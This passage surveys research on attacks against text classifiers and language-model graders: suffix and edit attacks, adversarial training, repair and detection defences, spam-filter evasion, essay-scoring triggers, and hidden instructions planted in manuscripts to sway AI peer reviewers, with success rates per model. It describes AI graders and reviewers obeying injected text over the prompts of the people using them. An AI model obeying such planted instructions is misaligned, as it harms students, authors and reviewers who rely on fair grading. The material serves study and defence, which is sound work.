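If concatenation and manipulation attacks exploited the same weakness, a defence that removed it would protect a classifier from both. If a defence helps against only one, the two attacks may exploit different weaknesses, or the defence may only have trained the classifier to recognise a superficial feature of that attack, such as where the added text appears. It therefore helps to measure how well a defence works against other attacks of the same kind before testing it against the other kind.

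Certified defences partly avoid the problem, because a proof specifies which changes it covers. The method of Huang and colleagues covers additions and edits together, though only a few at a time, while the non-negative spam filter covers only additions. Retrained classifiers, repair tools and attack detectors have no such proof, so only experiments can show where they stop working.

### Training classifiers on suffixes

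Howe and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on added text. They turned two families of language models into classifiers: Pythia, in ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Pythia faced six tasks:

- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful: pick the conversation in which a chatbot is more helpful.
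- Harmless: pick the conversation in which it is more harmless.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two passwords are identical.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 with only the first four. Besides greedy coordinate gradient and random choice, which each append ten tokens, they used a third attack, BEAST, which appends 25. BEAST builds its suffix one token at a time, using a small language model to propose likely next tokens and keeping the seven most damaging candidates at each step.

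Making a model larger did not reliably protect it. On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts, repeating three steps:

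1. Attack some of the training texts, using the classifier as it currently stands, and add 200 attacked texts to a growing pool.
2. Assemble 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are ordinary texts. The selection favours attacked texts that are recent or that the classifier finds difficult.
3. Train the classifier on these examples, save a copy, and start again with a stronger attack.

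On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took more computing power.

Training on the gradient attack also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random suffixes helped much less. It reduced the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and the reduction was even smaller for larger models.

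Moving the added text was a harder test. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of the protection they had gained from suffixes, while some small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put it at the start, models of all sizes lacked reliable protection. The prefix result comes from a single training run per model, because the attack takes a lot of compute, but it resembles what Jia and Liang found when they moved their distractor to the front of the paragraph.

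These tests vary where the added text goes and how the attacker finds it. They never change the original words, so they provide no direct evidence about attacks that use synonyms or misspellings. The prefix result suggests that the models had partly learned to discount strange text near the end. This would help little against edits, which can occur anywhere and need not look strange.

For a given model size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker needed more computing power to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. The increase was even smaller when the attacker used a position or method that the training had not covered.

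### Why repairing the last token is not enough

A classifier built from this type of language model reads text from left to right and bases its label on the last token's internal state, the list of numbers that represents that token and its context. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* why repairing only that state fails, although it would save computing power.

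The reason is attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a text draw information from earlier ones. Suppose an attacker appends ten tokens and the defence perfectly repairs the state of the tenth. In the next layer, the tenth position draws on the other nine again, and they still carry the attack. He and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the remaining damage. If the attacker added $k$ tokens and the last position is $T$, then

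$$\text{damage at position } T \;\geq\; \left\lVert \sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1} \alpha_t W \Delta_t \right\rVert - E$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the disturbance at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the weight that the last position gives to position $t$, and $W$ converts a state into the information it passes on. $E$ allows for imperfect repair and for changes in the attention weights. The inequality guarantees damage only when the sum exceeds $E$, so it shows how the attack can get through without proving that it always does.

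He and colleagues therefore repaired the last 20 positions. They trained a small repair module on disturbances made directly to the model's internal states, which takes less computation than searching for real suffixes. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on IMDB, extending the repair from one position to 20 reduced the gradient attack's success rate from 61% to 26%. The module also had to be placed in an early or middle layer, probably because the disturbance has already spread through the text by the last layers.

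They then placed the same number of added tokens at three positions.

| Position of the ten added tokens | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, last 20 positions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| End | 97% | 26% |
| 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% |
| Start | 26% | 24% |

He and colleagues conclude that the repair also helps against text added elsewhere. It did help against the infix, but the prefix result barely changed, and with only 100 reviews a two-point difference could easily be chance. The defence also reversed the order of the top two rows. In a review of more than about 200 tokens, text inserted 90% of the way through lies outside the last 20 positions, so the module can only repair that text's later effects.

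The same limit should apply to edits. He et al. prove that their repair can contain an attack if every disturbed position lies within the repaired stretch, but a synonym swapped into the second sentence of a long review lies far outside it. They left out attacks that rewrite the input because an attacker who may reformulate the whole text has much more freedom than one who may add ten tokens. This was a sensible way to keep the comparison fair, but it leaves unknown how well the repair works against edits.

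Training on internal disturbances didn't always protect against real suffixes, even though it isn't tied to any particular words. On PasswordMatch, after the whole Pythia model was retrained this way, the gradient attack still succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 92% against the undefended model. Training on real suffixes with Howe and colleagues' method reduced this to 4%. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, a newer model, training on internal disturbances worked better, leaving a success rate of 2%, compared with 58% after training on real suffixes. He and colleagues suggest that the password task is difficult because a ten-token suffix is almost as long as the prompt.

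### Training classifiers on edits

Training on one kind of edit doesn't reliably protect against other kinds either. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained text-message spam filters on some edits and tested them on others. Their visible edits included inserted spaces, swapped letters, digits in place of letters, and replacement words. They also used invisible characters and homoglyphs (lookalike letters from other alphabets).

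To test whether the invisible edits were a real threat, the researchers sent ten messages of each type between phones. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both an Android phone and an iPhone. Control characters that reverse the displayed order of letters did not, so the researchers excluded them.

The defence worked almost as well against similar edits, but considerably less well against homoglyphs. This is probably because a swapped letter leaves most of the word's pieces recognisable, while a Cyrillic letter rarely appears in the English text used to train the model. The good results may be somewhat overstated, because Salman and colleagues took the spam for their altered training examples from the test set, so some test messages could be variants of messages used in training.

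A competition to detect machine-written text produced a similar pattern. The entrants knew which attacks to expect because they had the code that generated them. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that their detectors handled many edits well, including extra spaces and deleted articles such as "the". The lowest results were for homoglyphs (49.2%), paraphrases (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%). Software can convert homoglyphs back to ordinary letters before classification, but no simple conversion restores the original wording of a paraphrase.

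Manipulation attacks therefore vary too much for a defence's success against typos to predict its success against synonyms, let alone against added sentences. As a remedy, Salman and colleagues combined several filters that split words differently, and flagged a message if any filter did. This caught more altered spam but also raised more false alarms. It might also help against added text, provided at least one filter was unaffected by the addition, but they did not test that.

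### Training on one attack and testing on the other

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether a defence against either attack works against the other. Their models give scores rather than labels. A retriever scores how well a passage matches a search query by comparing their vectors, and a reranker does so by processing the two texts together. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and the scores are used to train the chatbot.

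The edit attack inserted, deleted or swapped characters and duplicated, deleted or swapped words, for up to 512 steps. It started with an irrelevant passage or an inferior answer, and it succeeded if the altered passage ranked first or the altered answer beat the better one. The addition attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer, and succeeded if the score rose at all. The table shows the effect of training on each kind of attack. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

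| Model | Training | Edits: success | Edits: average steps | Added sentence: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 99.7% | 63 | 31.2% |
| Retriever | On edits | 94.8% | 161 | 29.5% |
| Retriever | On added text | 99.3% | 64 | 10.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 93.5% | 163 | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 94.2% | 122 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | On edits | 75.6% | 270 | 23.0% |
| Reranker | On added text | 96.2% | 112 | 0.2% |
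| Reranker | Combined | 80.8% | 273 | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 93.3% | 98 | 2.3% |
| Reward model | On edits | 67.0% | 256 | 1.8% |
| Reward model | On added text | 85.0% | 163 | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7% | 276 | 0.03% |

For the retriever and the reranker, training against one attack gave almost no protection against the other. Training the reranker on edits more than doubled the number of steps an edit attack needed, but added sentences succeeded slightly more often. Training it on added text almost eliminated the addition attack but made edit attacks slightly easier. For the reward model, however, training on added text raised the number of steps an edit attack needed from 98 to 163, about two fifths of the increase from training on edits. Any effect of training on edits against added sentences would have been hard to see, because added sentences rarely fooled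 the ordinary reward model.

The combined method also trained the models on word swaps chosen with gradients and on small disturbances to the vectors that represent the tokens. It protected all three models against both attacks, usually about as well as training on each attack alone. Average performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly for the retriever and reranker and fell slightly for the reward model. The two weaknesses seem largely separate, but a defender can reduce both in the same model. Training on vector disturbances alone gave only modest protection against either attack.

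The table shows how each defence changed the success of a given attack, but not which attack is stronger, because success means something different for each. The edits were much heavier than TextFooler's, and an attack that takes hundreds of steps can leave little of a short passage intact. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits made the models look safer than they were.

For classifiers that return a label, no published study appears to have retrained a model on edits and then measured its resistance to added text, or the reverse. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained hate speech models but tested each one only on the attack it had trained on. Arockiaraj and colleagues likewise report that training a sentiment classifier on triggers improved its resistance to triggers. Half of the missing experiment would need little new work, because Howe and colleagues saved a copy of each classifier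 after every training round, and someone could run TextFooler or a misspelling attack on those copies.

### Repairing the text before classification

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to restore the original text. Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020), in *No "Love" Lost*, argue that this is possible because attackers have to keep the text readable. A program may be able to use the same clues that let a person recover the message.

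Khieu (2019) reports this work in detail in *TSAR*. Khieu rebuilt the seven combinations of hate speech classifier and dataset that Gröndahl and colleagues had attacked, and designed a repair for each of four attacks. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the seven combinations, and the average without an attack was 0.66.

| Attack | Repair | F1 under attack | F1 after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
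| Two letters swapped inside a word | Find a dictionary word that differs by one swap | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| All spaces removed | Split the string back into words | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| "Love" inserted | Delete positive or neutral words that break the grammar | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Random letters put around words, as in "xxxhillxxx" | Find the longest dictionary word inside | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The repairs worked well, but each was tested only against the attack it was designed for. The typo repair looks for a word of the same length with the same letters and the same first and last letters. It would recover "foolish" from "foloish", but not from "f00lish", and it would leave an added sentence unchanged.

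A more serious limitation is that the repair for added words would probably miss a complete sentence added at the end of a post, such as "I love my garden", because the sentence is grammatical. Khieu's attack instead inserted "love" at a random place in the post, where it would often make a sentence ungrammatical. Inserting a word inside a sentence is also closer to manipulation than to concatenation as defined here, so the recovery from 0.33 to 0.63 is weak evidence that the repair protects against a well-written addition.

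Khieu did not try retraining against added words. Training on "love" alone would assume that the defender knows too much about the attack, while training on every harmless word could make those words lose their meaning for the classifier.

The argument that readable text can be repaired is more convincing for misspellings than for additions. A program can correct "foloish" with only a dictionary, but to remove an added sentence it has to decide which parts of the post matter, which is close to the classification problem itself. Restoring words and deleting sentences are also different operations, so a system that faces both attacks would probably need both repairs.

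### Detecting that someone has altered the text

Detectors try to identify an attacked text without restoring it. They differ in the clues they use:

- A spelling checker looks for words that are not in the dictionary.
- A perplexity detector looks for unusual word sequences. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, so gibberish should score highly whether the attacker added it or edited it in.
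- A rare-word detector replaces uncommon words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's output changes. This suits synonym attacks, which often use less common words, but a suffix made of common words could escape it.
- An uncertainty detector checks how unsure the classifier is about its own answer.
- A residue detector looks for traces in the vector that the classifier produces for the whole text.

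Raina and Gales designed the residue detector, which uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors for ordinary texts vary most. The first few directions contain most of the information that the classifier uses to choose a label. An attack has to change a text's vector along these directions, but it also tends to change it along later ones, which hardly affect the label. A simple linear classifier can learn to recognise this extra change, or residue, from examples of original and attacked texts.

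The study compared the detectors on synonym substitution in four classification tasks and on concatenation in a fifth task, grading transcripts of a spoken English test from 0 to 6. The concatenation attack added the same three words to every transcript and raised the average grade by 0.51. The table gives each detector's best F1 for identifying attacked texts.

| Task | Attack | Perplexity | Rare words | Uncertainty | Residue |
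|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25 words replaced | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Twitter (emotions) | 6 words replaced | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| AG News (news topics) | 40 words replaced | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 25 words replaced | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Speaking test (grades) | 3 words added | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

If half the texts were attacked, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, and perplexity barely improved on that for either attack. The other results also call for caution, because AG News articles average only about 40 words. An attack that replaces up to 40 words can rewrite nearly the whole text, which should make it easier to detect.

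The 0.99 on the speaking test doesn't show that additions are generally easier to detect than edits, because the task is different and the attacker used the same three words every time. The residue detector was trained on transcripts with the same ending, so it may have needed to recognise only one phrase.

Howe and colleagues also found evidence against relying on perplexity to detect added text. They measured the perplexity of 21 texts before and after BEAST added a suffix. The average perplexity rose in nine texts and fell in the other 12, and the most surprising stretch of ten tokens became more surprising in only two. BEAST chooses tokens to which a language model assigns fairly high probability, and some ordinary texts contain very odd sequences. Any threshold strict enough to catch the suffixes would therefore flag many genuine texts.

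Raina and Gales also ran one direct test across the two kinds of attack. They trained a residue detector on tweets with six-word substitutions, but no concatenation attacks, and tested it on tweets with three words appended. This concatenation attack fooled the emotion classifier 59% of the time. The detector's F1 was 0.81, close to the 0.84 it achieved on substitutions.

The result suggests that both attacks affect the classifier's vectors in similar ways. They may still exploit different weaknesses, because different causes of error could produce an unusual vector. The test also covers only one dataset and one direction, from edits to additions. Still, defenders who don't know which attack to expect have a reason to try this type of detector, since retraining carried over poorly in most of Tamber and colleagues' tests.

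An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid words that trigger it. Under this restriction, the substitution attacks kept only 25–30% of their original success. On IMDB, for example, their success rate fell from 70% to 19%. The concatenation attack on the speaking test kept about 45% of its effect, raising the average grade by 0.23 instead of 0.51. The tasks and measures differ, so this is only a hint that concatenation attacks are better at avoiding detection. An attacker who appends text has a much wider choice of words, which could explain such a difference.

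## Classifiers in use and language models that classify

Spammers were already using both kinds of attack on working filters in 2004. Such cases show what attackers choose to do, but they are poor evidence of how often an attack works. Nobody sees the spam that a filter blocks, a student whose trick fails has no reason to mention it, and companies rarely publish their logs. Services also change. For example, Google's Perspective later gave high toxicity scores to misspellings that had evaded it in 2017.

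### Added words and misspellings in spam

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how spammers developed the two tactics side by side. They wrote "vi@gra" because filters had learned that "Viagra" appears mostly in spam, and they began adding words that filters had learned were typical of legitimate mail.

Small differences between filters affected which attacks worked. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that the filter POPFile counted every repetition of a word in a message, which let a spammer sway it by repeating one word. The filters SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored repetitions.

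Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers using Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, which estimates each word's weight separately, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all the weights together. They then calculated how many words an attacker would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Where the attacker needed test messages, the table gives their number in brackets.

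| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898–1,920 words | 845–2,110 words |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam, best source | 112 words | 149 words |
| First useful words found by testing | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

The testing method starts by finding a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. The attacker adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, and any word that makes it pass is useful. Without such tests, the attacker must guess which source of words to use. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the number of words rose from 149 to 735.

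Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam to the filters. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that so many spammers in the Hotmail data had already padded their messages this way that the filters had learned to treat random words as a sign of spam.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to attack for a spammer who could test it. Nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it, because it gave some words very large weights.

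Lowd and Meek added words chosen to get spam past the filters, stopping when a message got through or had 100 extra words. The filters blocked between 63% and 99.9% less spam, but after retraining on attacked messages, they blocked about as much as before the attack. This protection lasts only while the operator retrains faster than spammers find new words. Retraining can also make a filter block legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a filter that classified messages as spam too readily after such words had contaminated its training data.

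Lowd and Meek used real messages, but they tested the altered spam on their own filters rather than sending it through Hotmail, and they estimated the word counts from the filters' weights. They left misspelling for future work, so they measured the effect of only one of the two tactics they recorded spammers using.

### Essay scoring

Automatic essay scoring affects people who aren't trying to attack it. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) cites complaints that the system used in the US state of Utah gave students lower scores for using keywords relevant to the question and higher scores for including unrelated material. The complaints suggest a real fault, but they don't show how many students added irrelevant text and gained nothing.

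Singla and colleagues looked for the cause in three scoring models trained on essays by high school students. SkipFlow is meant to measure how well an essay's ideas connect, a memory network compares each essay with stored examples, and the third model uses BERT. The table gives the results for two edits and for three added words. The ranges cover five essay questions, and the attacker used different words to raise scores than to lower them.

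| Change to the essay | Measure | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | Average change in score | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| A fifth of the words replaced with similar ones | Average change in score | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3% |
| Three words added to raise the score | Essays whose score rose | 43–100% | 41–89% | 46–89% |
| Three words added to lower the score | Essays whose score fell | 14–81% | 15–80% | 27–77% |

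Shuffling an essay's sentences, which should ruin it, barely changed the scores, and about half of the scores that changed went up. Singla and colleagues could also delete 40% of an essay's words, starting with those the memory network relied on least, and change its score by less than 1%. But adding three words raised scores on one question by half the scale on average. The search for these words followed the universal trigger method of Wallace and colleagues.

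Two experienced human raters disagreed with the models' scores in both cases. They said that shuffled and shortened essays deserved lower scores, and that the added words deserved a small deduction.

In this experiment, edits exposed overstability and additions exposed oversensitivity, the reverse of the pairing that Jia and Liang proposed for question answering and images. The pairing depends on whether the change is meant to affect the correct output. These edits were meant to damage the essay, so a good scorer should have lowered the score, whereas an attacker who swaps in a synonym tries to keep the meaning the same. Students would gain little from the edits. The additions are the practical threat, because one student can find a phrase that raises scores and share it with others. In one test, phrases made for one essay question raised the scores of 95% of essays on another.

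### Added text as evidence and as instruction

The spam filters and essay scorers had a fixed task, so added text could affect their output only as evidence. A language model that classifies by following a prompt can also wrongly treat the added text as part of its instructions.

Suppose a teacher's prompt $I$ asks a model to grade an answer $x$, and the student adds the text $s$. The model receives all three as one sequence of tokens, and $s$ can raise the grade in two ways:

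- As evidence: the model still follows $I$, but it rates $x + s$ more highly than $x$.
- As an instruction: the model stops following $I$ and does what $s$ asks, such as awarding full marks.

Training a model to ignore commands in submitted text, or filtering out text that looks like a command, should stop attacks that inject commands. Neither defence should have much effect on an attack phrase that contains no command. Jev fits this pattern, since it resisted injected commands but not suffixes found by search.

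Manipulation attacks mostly work by changing the evidence a classifier uses to choose a label. They can rarely give a prompted language model a command, because a command usually needs words of its own, which concatenation attacks can add.

### Language models as graders

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that would raise the score of any text. They built each phrase one word at a time, always adding the word that most raised the average score on a small set of texts. The phrases did not have to contain a command. They found the phrases using FlanT5-xl, a small open model, and then tried them on other models.

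The study compared two ways of grading. In absolute scoring, the model gives each text a score from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it decides which of two texts is better, and the grader averages the results from showing the texts in both orders. The table shows how adding four words to news summaries or chatbot replies affected FlanT5-xl's grading.

| Quality judged | Absolute score, before and after | Chance of winning a comparison, before and after |
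|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

The two measures use different units, so Raina and colleagues also ranked each attacked text against the unaltered competing texts. Adding four words put nearly every text first under absolute scoring, while ranks improved only slightly under pairwise comparison.

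Their explanation is that a phrase attacking an absolute score only has to push the text into a region where the model happens to give high scores, while in a comparison the phrase has to make its text beat whatever text appears beside it. The extra protection requires more calls to the model. Comparing every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 calls, while scoring them takes 16. The experiment didn't test commands, so it doesn't show whether a comparison would resist an added instruction to prefer one text.

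The phrases had mixed success when transferred to Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, which are all now old models. They worked well on nearly every model when it scored the continuity of a reply, but less well when the stronger models scored overall quality.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested newer graders on answers to 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 real student responses to each. The attacker had to use the same text for every question, as a student who prepared it before an exam would. One attack used handwritten commands to ignore the marking scheme. Another put 32 invented examples before the answer, each a student response that had supposedly earned full marks. A third used a language model to refine the added text by trial and error.

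Across the three attacks and five graders, the score rose in 56.9% of cases, but the results differed greatly between models. Commands raised the scores of 84–91% of answers graded by Gemini 3 Flash, but fewer than 10% of those graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The invented examples worked much better than commands on Claude, raising 20–72% of scores, depending on the set of questions.

The examples mislead the model about what deserves full marks. They are neither plain commands nor evidence about the student's answer, so a grader that learns to ignore commands can still be vulnerable to other kinds of misleading text.

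Li, Filippov and colleagues also tried two defences. One adds a warning to the grader's prompt, and the other uses PIGuard, a separate model that screens answers for injected text. The table shows how often the score still rose.

| Grader | Commands, with warning | Commands, with PIGuard | Examples, with warning | Examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
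| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The screening model worked better, especially against commands, which resemble the attacks that such models are trained to detect. Its results hold only if the grader can give every flagged answer the score it would have received without the attack. A real system would first have to remove the added text or pass the answer to a teacher, who would immediately notice 32 invented examples.

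The success rates count any rise in score, however small, and the experiment had no neutral text for comparison, so some of the lowest rates could be due to chance.

There is little evidence from grading services in use. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on language models that judge text and found that no model family resisted them consistently. Its standard attacks had limited effect on PAI-Judge, a deployed judging application. Tests on a model alone may therefore overstate the risk to a complete service, but this result comes from only one application.

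### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in their manuscripts, in case a peer reviewer gave the paper to a language model. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv, with the instructions in white or microscopic text. In ten manuscripts, the instructions were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. In the other three, they specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

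Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction would be enough to reveal the use of AI, whereas all of these instructions helped the author.

The count of 18 is a minimum. An author can hide an instruction in the version that goes to reviewers and delete it before making the paper public, so a search mainly finds papers whose authors forgot to delete it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports a later example. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version didn't contain the instruction.

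Retraction Watch reports that a hidden instruction also appeared in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher has since retracted the paper. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the paper's authors confirmed inserting the text. Neither report establishes whether a hidden instruction influenced a review.

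Early tests gave mixed results. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added instructions found in real preprints to two rejected papers, and GPT-4o's reviews still listed weaknesses as well as strengths.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a much larger test with 12 models and 898 papers submitted to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They used an altered font to hide a short command at the start of each paper, so that a person saw an ordinary notice while software extracted the command. The table covers papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the command, and gives ranges across three conference years.

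| Reviewing model | Papers whose score rose | Papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29–46% | 27–46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |

Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most recent of the 12, was among the easiest to influence. The rows cover different papers because each model was tested on papers it had scored low itself. GPT-5.4 scored harshly, with at least 88% of papers below 8, so many of its papers' scores had further to rise.

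The command's position and wording also affected scores. With Gemini 3 Flash, a command at the end of the paper raised 91% of scores, more than at any other position tested, and repeating the command brought no consistent gain.

The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, have since used the same technique on reviewers. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), they hid instructions in every submission to catch reviewers who used language models against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken these rules.

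This is the clearest evidence from real use that text added to a document can act as an instruction. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model that ignored the hidden text, or how many deleted the telltale phrases afterwards. The organisers' instructions also asked for harmless wording, and a model may follow such a request more readily than a demand for a favourable verdict.

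The organisers' traps make hidden text harder to interpret. NeurIPS used similar traps in 2026, and The Scientist describes a reviewer who rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the hidden instruction. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same instruction in a second paper.

ICML 2025 said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that a hidden request for a favourable review is misconduct, even if the reviewer was forbidden to use a language model, but that hidden text to detect such use is allowed. ICLR 2026 also classified hidden instructions to language models as misconduct. Some authors learned that policy had changed only when a conference rejected their paper, as one told the Blog of the APA for *llm usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025). Screening software can compare the text extracted from a file with the text visible on the page, which should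 catch most hidden additions before they reach a model.

### Rewriting the paper instead

An author can also influence a language model without hiding anything. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise papers for up to eight rounds, guided by the reviewing model's comments. The system could rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion, and rephrase the description of the methods, but it could not change the experiments, figures, equations or results.

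Across Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Changing how the paper presented its contribution worked much better than polishing sentences. Answering criticisms often made the reviews worse, and emphasising strengths worked better.

Smaller edits can be enough to raise a paper's ratings from an AI reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded only the abstract, without knowing which model would review the paper. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, took about five minutes per paper and cost about $1. It raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

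GPT-5.4 Mini was also tested in the hidden-command experiment of Li, Xiong and colleagues, and it never raised a low-scoring paper to 8 or more. The papers and measures differ, but the two results suggest that resistance to commands gives little protection against rewording. Gemini 3 Flash was vulnerable to both hidden commands and rewording.

The higher scores are less clearly errors. Reviewers assess clarity of writing, so a human might also prefer the revised paper. Yang and colleagues argue that the gain is too large, given that the scientific evidence stayed the same. To settle the question, human reviewers would have to score both versions without knowing which was which.

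Rewriting is also much harder to detect in practice. Anyone can search a file for a hidden command, but a paper revised to get a better rating from a language model looks like a carefully edited one. Known cases therefore consist almost entirely of hidden text, though rewriting may be more common.
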